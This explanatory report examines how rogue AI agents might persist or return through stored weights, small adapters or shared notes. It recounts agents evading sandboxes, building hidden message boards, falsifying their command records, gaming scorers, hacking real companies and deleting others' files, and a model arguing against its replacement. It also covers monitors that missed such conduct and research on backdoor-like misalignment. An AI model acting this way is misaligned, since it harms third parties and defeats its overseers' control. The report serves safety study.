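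ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes advice from Anthropic's researchers to make systems more secure but also to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay". On the Dahlem scale, that would be control rather than eradication. According to 华尔街见闻, their study also describes how the worm could be stopped. If each infected device led to fewer than one new infection on average, the worm would die out, as Guinea worm would in dogs. Better-secured devices could bring the number below one without anyone deleting stored files, but a copy restarted from those files could spread again if security had since slipped.

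### What must already be running

None of the stored files in these experiments started by itself. Each test began with a running model, an instruction from a person, and a target computer that was switched on and connected. Software can restart a dormant copy only if some program is already running and can reach the file. That program also needs a computer with enough memory for the model, and either permission to run software there or a way to run it without permission.

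An ordinary program can restart a stored model if the file and the computer are already in place. For example, a server can load the model every time it is switched on, or a timer can load it on a chosen date. An AI agent becomes useful when the hardware is unfamiliar, the first attempt fails or the program has to break into a computer. Investigators who shut down a rogue agent would therefore also have to check the machine's start-up settings and timers, even if nobody had hidden anything there on purpose. Otherwise the agent might return the next time the machine was switched on.

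| Where the dormant copy is | What could restart it without a person |
|---|---|
| Unplugged drive | Nothing, until a person connects it |
| Computer set to load the model | Its own start-up program or timer, once the power is on |
| Backup server on a company's network | A running program or agent with access to the server |
| Public model library | Any running agent with internet access and a suitable computer |

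If investigators stopped every rogue agent and removed every such start-up program, the main risk would again be people restarting the stored weights. But an agent from a different lineage, even one that is not rogue, could also restart them. In Palisade's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy of a Qwen model in a larger share of its runs than any Qwen model did. An ordinary company's agent could restart a rogue agent's weights by mistake, for example if someone asked it to get an old server working again and the files were still on the disk.

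## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: whether a rogue agent is its weights, its adapter or its stored text

A restart brings back the same rogue agent only if the stored file contains whatever made the agent go rogue. That could be the weights, a small adapter, or stored text such as instructions and notes. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI built an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had erased an earlier board two days before, but the behaviour came back.

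### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to separate them from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a shared store of program packages on OpenAI's servers. On 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the store to the internet, partly with the help of these notes.

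An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not understand its significance. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused the store to fail. OpenAI took it offline and on 6 July replaced it with a rebuilt version that had none of the old messages.

Testing resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some have no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

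OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages in the store again. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, got into the company's servers on 11 July, and copied private data and code. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

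Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already calculated the expected answers, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

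Sceptics have questioned how OpenAI presented the incident. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that stories about dangerous models also signal to investors that the models are powerful. The outside investigation partly addresses this concern, although OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts, and caught it making errors.

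### What came back after the first clean-up

Rebuilding the store on 6 July accidentally tested whether the agents' behaviour depended only on their shared text. The rebuild removed that text but left the agents' weights unchanged. The message board still returned, which suggests that the text was not the only thing that carried the behaviour.

The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and the agents' messages resumed about 19 hours later, at 16:01 on 8 July, according to OpenAI. Agents had previously written notes in files, but now they put their messages in folder names. The agent that started the main board that night did not know about a small board that had appeared a few hours earlier.

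The weights probably carried the tendency across the gap. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed. It later searched the records of one training run and found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become much more common as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools in ways that OpenAI did not intend, and such rewards change the weights.

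But most agents with the same weights never used the board, so the weights alone cannot explain which agents joined. One difference was the task, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Another was how long an agent could work, since agents with larger allowances had more time to explore the store.

The messages strongly influenced agents that found them. Early on 11 July an agent posted a working way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives the number of attackers as 533, but in the original report that is the number of agents on the board as the attack began.

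A single message could change what an agent did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

This is good evidence that text spread the attack, but it does not show how much the text could have done by itself. Nearly all the agents on the board had been looking for ways to cheat before they found it. A fairer test would show the messages to randomly chosen agents, including some with easy tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the research model.

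Agents also used text to pass on skills and unfinished work. The agent that started the main board was called PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger allowance appeared. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the second agent later directed hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The board remained, and agents that found it after 13 July copied the earlier agents' method for signing messages.

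Some agents came up with the same ideas without reading them on the board. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. At least three found ways to falsify the record of their own commands before another agent posted instructions that many others copied. Agents with the same weights and similar problems often arrived at the same solution, and the rest could read it in the stored text instead of working it out themselves.

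### The second clean-up

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It later removed the store from the research environment. This time it also shut down the research models. By 23 July it believed it had stopped every system running that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved during training.

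OpenAI kept the weights but moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. The research model is now a dormant copy with a known owner, like the smallpox virus in its two official repositories. OpenAI's report of 26 August mentions no later message board.

The agents were easier to stop than a self-sustaining population would be. They did not copy their weights or rent their own computers, so OpenAI could end the incident by switching off its own machines. Even so, OpenAI needed six extra days to find the last running version of its model on its own servers.

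The text had meanwhile spread beyond OpenAI. During the attack, agents also left files on outside services and in Hugging Face datasets. In a separate case, agents taking a timed research test had posted thousands of messages on public wikis. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a human moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents noticed the pattern and made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last.

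Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had since found messages on 12 more websites, some from before and some from after the period they had first studied. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites. The researchers had also published the wiki messages they collected, and Willison turned these into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download. Most of the text is harmless test answers. If it had contained a rogue agent's plans, the investigation would have made more copies of them.

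### What a copy of the weights keeps

A plain copy of the weights keeps everything that training put into the model, including its skills and any bad tendencies, but not what an agent learned while running. If someone restarted OpenAI's research model from storage, it would probably still tend to look for hidden channels when stuck, but it would have none of the passwords, files or plans from July.

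A model's weights may also encode where to find text stored elsewhere. Nobody has explained how so many agents found the same neglected German wiki, but Willison suggests that training might have taught the model where to look. If so, a restarted agent with the same weights would find its way back to any messages that remained there.

If the agent is its weights, investigators have to find every copy of a large and fairly recognisable file. They also have to decide which related models count as the same agent. OpenAI stopped work on models derived from the research model, which seems reasonable. But a different internal model had gained administrator access to the store on 19 July, and that model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. Counting every related model would make Astra, a commercial product, part of the reservoir.

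Eradication is harder if the agent runs on an unmodified public model, because every downloaded copy of that model is then a dormant copy of the agent, including copies people use for ordinary tasks such as translation. Eradicating the agent would mean preventing a harmless and popular file from ever running as an agent.

### How small an adapter can be

An adapter avoids this difficulty because it separates what is peculiar to one agent from the public model underneath. The most common kind is called a low-rank adapter. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Retraining a matrix in full could change every number in it. A low-rank adapter leaves the matrix as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

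W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many as W. At two bytes each, these take up about 260 kilobytes.

An addition this small can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject it was trained on. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The team found a weaker effect in an open-weight Qwen model that they had changed only with a rank-32 adapter.

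Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the change much smaller. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on examples of bad medical advice and attached it to one matrix of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. That matrix measures 5,120 by 13,824, so the adapter needs only 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 numbers, or about 38 kilobytes. The model still gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

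These models wrote alarming things in reply to questions, but they did not escape, copy themselves or pursue a plan for weeks. An adapter of this size probably gives the base model a new tendency but no new skills. A rogue agent built this way would need a base model that could already break into computers.

If the adapter is the agent, the copies of the base model on other people's disks are not part of the reservoir. The adapter needs a base model to run, as a virus needs living cells to grow, but those copies are everywhere and do no harm by themselves. Investigators would only have to find the adapter. It works properly only with the model it was trained for, so they would also know which base model to watch.

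But the adapter is much harder to find than the weights. A 38-kilobyte file fits in an email, and a network monitor looking for large transfers would miss it. Anyone can also add the adapter to the weights, as in the formula, and save the result as a complete model, which leaves no separate adapter to find.

Someone who has lost the adapter can also train another. In a follow-up study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in one misaligned model. Suppressing the same pattern also removed much of the bad behaviour from models they had trained on different data, so different adapters seem to rely on something already in the base model. Defenders might be able to use this to suppress the behaviour, but it also means that a few thousand training examples could be as useful to keep as the adapter.

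### The same notes on another model

An agent's instructions, program and notes can outlast its weights. In July, agents on GPT-5.6 Sol used the same message board and some of the same methods as agents on the research model. The model that got into the store on 19 July had its own training, but it found a stored key and a program that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. It used these to gain the administrator access those agents had once had. OpenAI notes that agents did not need to keep their own programs running there, because they could create new credentials whenever they needed them.

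Palisade's experiments are a second example. Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen weights, and if an agent is its program and instructions, those agents had moved to a different model. But the runs do not show that Qwen would have continued what Claude had begun.

Stored text has an effect only if a model can use it and does not refuse. A weak model could read PHASEONE10841's findings and fail to use them, and some agents on the board declined to help although they had the same weights as those that joined. Other text can also counteract the stored text. OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions) and harness. A criminal restarting an agent would leave those instructions out.

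It can be hard to tell whether a note belongs to one agent or to several. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left such notes "apparently for future versions of itself". Those future versions might be later stages of the same run, after the agent's working memory had filled up, or unrelated agents with other tasks. The first case would be routine, since agents constantly write notes to themselves, although notes about evading controls are unusual. The post considers a habit of note-taking more likely than a plan to help other agents, and asks OpenAI for the details that would show which it was.

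If the agent is its stored text, no model file is part of the reservoir, and any sufficiently capable model could bring the agent back. The text is small. On 9 July the list of top-level messages on the main board already took up 14 megabytes, about one 8,500th the size of the 119-gigabyte Qwen file. A useful selection might fill a few pages, and people could share it as they already share texts meant to revive a chatbot's persona.

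Searching for the text would be close to hopeless. Anybody can reword, translate or encrypt a page of instructions, so checksums would be little help. In July, the agents compressed many of their files and split them into hundreds or thousands of fragments, and the investigators could not decode all of them even though they had the complete board.

### Deciding what to look for

The table sets out what each answer would require.

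| If the rogue agent is its... | Investigators must find | Example of size | Do ordinary copies of a public base model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy, including compressed and retrained versions | 119 gigabytes | Yes, if the agent runs on unmodified public weights |
| Adapter | Every copy, and every model that already includes it | 38 kilobytes | No |
| Instructions and notes | Every version, in any wording | A few pages to many megabytes | No |

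Derek Parfit considered a similar question in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, where he imagined a person who divides into two people, both of whom remember the original's life. He argued that it matters little which of them, if either, is the original, as long as enough of the original's psychology continues. Software divides like this whenever someone copies it. For eradication, too, whether a restarted agent is the same one matters less than whether it would do the same things.

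Work on language models helps explain why the weights alone are a poor way to identify a rogue agent. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as a character that the model plays. One model can play many characters, depending on the text it receives. That fits the events of July, when the same weights produced agents that led the attack, agents that refused to join it and thousands that never came across it. Deleting the weights would remove all these characters, while the model could still play a character again after that character's notes were deleted.

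Jan Kulveit makes a related point in his 2025 essay *The Pando Problem*. Pando is a grove of aspens in Utah with tens of thousands of trunks and a single root system, so it can be counted as many trees or as one. Felling a trunk removes a tree only in the first sense, because the roots can send up another. Stopping the agents on 12 July was similar, because it left in place what could be used to start new ones.

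A workable rule is that the reservoir is whatever would bring the behaviour back when added to what is already publicly available. For OpenAI's research model, the reservoir is the private weights, because the board returned after OpenAI had erased the text. For a public model with a harmful adapter, it is the adapter and any model that includes it. For an unmodified public model with unusual instructions, it is the instructions. Ordinary copies of a public model do not count in any of these cases.

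The things this rule covers can change over time. Once someone publishes an agent's notes, anyone can get them. A more capable model might also work out on its own how to do what an older one needed notes for, as some of the agents in July did with mailboxes. If a public model behaved this way whenever somebody gave it an impossible task and enough time, there would be no adapter or set of notes to destroy. The next rogue agent would then be a case of re-emergence, even if it behaved exactly like the last one.

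## Similar incidents in unrelated models: removing one lineage and preventing the next

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The two companies train their models separately, so deleting every copy of OpenAI's research model would not have prevented the incidents involving Claude.

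### Claude's break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

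Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it within an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

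In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That incident and at least one of the other three, from April, happened before OpenAI's agents left their first known note on 12 May, so Claude cannot have picked up the behaviour from them. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported more hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute also lists a similar incident at Meta.

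None of the Claude models tried to copy itself. Each worked alone, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated. These were not rogue AIs in the full sense, but agents at both companies turned to real systems after failing to complete a hacking task in the intended way.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. By early September it instead blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

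Mythos 5, for example, recognised early that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then argued that the internet must be fake because the date was 2026 and it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' security certificates, which were genuine. Other instances of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When researchers restarted the model partway through the incident with stronger hints that it was attacking real systems, it stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous.

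Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, but did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. Anthropic probably made the problem worse in Mythos 5 by leaving out training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It had prepared these tasks, but employees found the final version, trained without them, more usable. The company later continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

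The audits before release gave no warning because none had included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When that reasoning was removed, it flagged about half.

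Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board with notes on how to do it. None of the eight standard Claude models tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. The simulated security flaws were easy to exploit, so the test measured willingness to attack rather than skill. The result is still good evidence that flawed training can produce much the same behaviour in another company's model, even when the two models share no weights.

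### How often different models cheat

Reward hacking, or cheating on a test, means satisfying the scorer without properly doing the task. It is much milder than breaking into a company, but Anthropic suspects that rewarding it in training also makes models more willing to cross other boundaries. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, each averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using.

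| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several, including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

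All 20 models, from at least seven developers, cheated at least occasionally. The developers did not need to copy one another's weights to end up with the same fault. The fault may still have common causes, because they train their models in similar ways and on much of the same internet text.

The rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. Anthropic's fell from 14.1 per cent in Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent in Opus 5.5. The samples are small, but Opus 5's rate is well above the range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent that Faisal gives for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has also used AI agents to develop extra training against ten common faults, such as deception, and reports that the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

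Newer models can behave worse than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The high attack rates of the open-weight models matter most for rogue AI, because their developers cannot correct the copies people have downloaded.

### Two separate goals

To remove a lineage, investigators would have to find every descendant of one rogue agent, stop the lineage's running agents, and secure or destroy its whole reservoir. The task is finite, but it may be impossible to confirm that it is complete.

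Preventing re-emergence means changing how developers train, test and release new models so that no unrelated rogue agent appears. This task lasts as long as anyone develops new models, and a single careless developer could undo it.

Suppose a defeated rogue agent has left 20 dormant copies, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being restarted in a given year. That makes 0.1 restarts a year on average, or one a decade. Suppose also that developers publish five strong open-weight models a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of giving rise to a new rogue agent. That adds another 0.1 cases a year. The two sources together would produce about one case every five years.

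If investigators destroyed all 20 copies, they would remove the lineage, but a new rogue agent would still appear about once a decade. If developers made every new model safe but the copies survived, the old agent would return about once a decade. Destroying the copies and halving the risk from new models would still leave one case every 20 years. These figures are invented, but they show that eradicating rogue AI in general requires both destroying the copies and making every new model safe.

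### Descent through text and training data

One agent can influence another without passing on any weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents had no examples to copy and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The influence carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

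A third of the agents therefore needed no example, and most of the others followed one. If investigators found the same trick on two servers, they could not tell from the trick alone whether one agent had learned it from the other.

Developers can make such an influence permanent through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The new models' weights descend from Qwen and Llama, but many of their reasoning habits come from DeepSeek's models. If a developer did this with a rogue agent's output, perhaps without knowing where the text came from, the new model might acquire some of the agent's behaviour.

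Removing the harmful text might not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. In another test, the numbers came from a model that had become broadly harmful through training on insecure code. A model trained on those numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of unrelated questions.

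The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same weights or very similar ones. This is roughly because training a model to imitate another's output moves its weights slightly towards the other's. If the two started from similar weights, this also makes the model more like the other on unrelated subjects. A rogue agent based on Qwen might therefore pass on a hidden trait to another Qwen model through harmless-looking text, but probably not to Gemini.

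Later work suggests that the effect is even more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and only when they trained an adapter rather than all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9 per cent with none, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. The study looked at harmless preferences such as favourite animals, so the effect may be stronger for other traits, but accidental inheritance by this route seems unlikely to be common.

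Deliberate contamination is a more serious concern. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI system, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed an automated safety screen and still made a small research model misbehave. The system could practise against the screen, which an outsider usually could not do.

Harmful training also tends to have similar results whatever the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model trained on bad behaviour in one subject fits its training data better by becoming harmful in general than by behaving badly only in that subject. Two unrelated models can therefore end up alike because becoming harmful in general was the easiest outcome for both.

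A sensible rule is to count a model as a descendant if it contains copied weights, or if it behaves as the rogue agent did only because that agent's output was in its training data. Checking the second condition properly would mean retraining the model without that output, which is practical for a small adapter but would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

### Testing where a model came from

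Investigators can recognise altered copies, which a checksum misses, by comparing the models' weights. Developers start training from random weights, and two models that started from different ones keep different internal arrangements even if they learn from the same text. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford used this fact to build a statistical test. They measured how closely two models' internal parts corresponded, then shuffled the parts of one model in ways that did not change its output and measured again. If the models are unrelated, the probability that the real match is closer than all of 999 shuffled ones is one in 1,000.

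The Stanford team tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including models that had gone through a lot of further training. Someone could defeat this test by rearranging a model's weights to hide its origin. The team designed a second test that withstands such changes but, unlike the first, doesn't give exact probabilities. Neither test detects distillation into a model with a different origin, because distillation doesn't copy weights.

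If investigators can only send questions to a model, they have to compare its answers with those of the suspected ancestor. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena did this in 2025 with more than 600 models of up to four billion weights. They correctly identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models they flagged were derived.

That would be good enough for a dispute over a licence, but not for finding every descendant. If a lineage has ten altered versions and the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching each, independently of the others, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. At 80 per cent it is 11 per cent. If the test also wrongly flagged one unrelated model in 100, a search of a library of 10,000 models would produce about 100 false alarms along with eight or nine of the ten real descendants.

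These methods also show only that two models are related. If a rogue agent runs on a public Qwen model, thousands of models that had no part in the incident will test as related to it.

### Whether one lineage is worth pursuing

If new rogue agents keep appearing, hunting for copies of old ones may seem pointless. If each of the five new models a year in the earlier example had a 20 per cent chance of producing a rogue agent, there would be an average of one new case a year, plus 0.1 restarts of the old agent. Destroying all 20 old copies would reduce that total by only 9 per cent. Investigators might achieve more by helping developers to fix their training, or by securing the computers that any rogue agent would need.

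But this calculation treats all rogue agents as equally harmful. If the old agent would do 100 times as much damage as a typical new one, it would account for 91 per cent of the expected harm despite returning only once a decade. An agent that had already survived repeated attempts to shut it down might well be that much worse than one that any engineer who noticed it could switch off. Similarly, smallpox was worth eradicating even though new infectious diseases kept appearing.

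Hunting down copies of a rogue agent makes most sense when the agent is far more dangerous than anything people can already download and only a few people or machines hold copies. Weights stolen from a leading laboratory could meet both conditions for a while. OpenAI's research model arguably met them in July, and locking up its checkpoints was easy because they were all on the company's own servers. An unmodified public model with a page of unusual instructions meets neither, and hunting for its copies would take people away from preventing the next case.

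The two goals also compete less than argued, because they mostly need different people. Police and network operators trace copies, while developers change how they train models. The main exception is the few specialists who can work out why a model misbehaved. Anthropic's researchers needed weeks to examine three incidents and still could not fully explain them. If such specialists had to choose between the two goals, they should usually look for the cause, since other models may have the same fault.

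## Retired models and their keepers: who would restart stored weights

Finding a rogue agent's dormant copies matters more if someone is likely to run one. There is no public record of anyone restarting a rogue AI. But OpenAI restored an ordinary model after withdrawing it, thousands of users campaigned to keep that model, and in 2023 someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity.

### Companies that keep old models

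AI companies retire models because running them is expensive, but storing the weights costs very little. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of future models that its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of its retired models. Some users prefer a particular old model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Most speculatively, the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic also cites safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical way to do so.

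If models behave worse when they expect to disappear, a policy of deleting old weights could make rogue behaviour more likely. The evidence is weak, because the test scenarios were fictional and Anthropic reports no test of whether its promise to preserve weights changes how models behave.

Others object to retirement for the models' own sake. Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. Someone who believed this might restart a stored model out of kindness. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested that Anthropic itself should occasionally run its old models.

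Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic also says it hopes to make other past models public again.

Anthropic would run these models on servers it controls, where engineers can stop them, so restarting one would not by itself create a rogue agent. But the 2025 promise makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. It also does not cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed. A buyer with other plans might then acquire them.

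### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users liked its warm, often flattering style. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, but users protested so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

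In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who wanted to keep the model because they had built their work around its particular habits. One of them called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

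Few of the protesters asked for the weights. Wu found that 976 posts, or 3.5 per cent of those that made a specific demand, called for long-term preservation, open weights or a way to run the model independently. These figures are approximate because Wu used a language model to classify the posts and has not yet checked how reliably it identified the demands.

Petitions show a similar gap. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, while one asking OpenAI to release the weights for research had 472.

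The campaigners have gradually asked for less. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model's risks low in areas such as hacking and autonomy. OpenAI had not replied by October, according to 量子位. A separate petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), cites Anthropic's promise as a precedent.

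None of these people could restart GPT-4o, because OpenAI never published the weights. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some tried to build imitations instead. By contrast, when Microsoft's image generator Mage-Flow, whose weights had been public, disappeared from Hugging Face, a single user with a copy put it back. Restarting a model therefore depends more on access to its weights than on how many people want it back.

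*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Users protested GPT-4o's retirement, but they had ordinary reasons to miss it, so the protests do not show that the model tried to cause them. If users were as fond of a rogue agent, some might store its weights and run them again.

### Texts meant to revive a persona

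Some users already keep texts they hope will bring a chatbot's persona back. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites for people who believed their chatbot had "awakened". Most cases seemed to have begun with GPT-4o, and they became common in April 2025. Lopez called the personas Spiral Personas because they wrote so often about spirals.

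Lopez found two kinds of text, "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a short prompt meant to produce a persona of this general type in a new chat. A spore is a fuller record of a particular persona, which lets a user continue it later or move it to another company's model. Users shared instructions for writing spores. Most kept their spores to themselves, but a few spread them widely.

Lopez's many examples are good evidence that people write, store and share such texts, but they can't show how common the practice is. Lopez went looking for these accounts and did not count how many of them shared texts.

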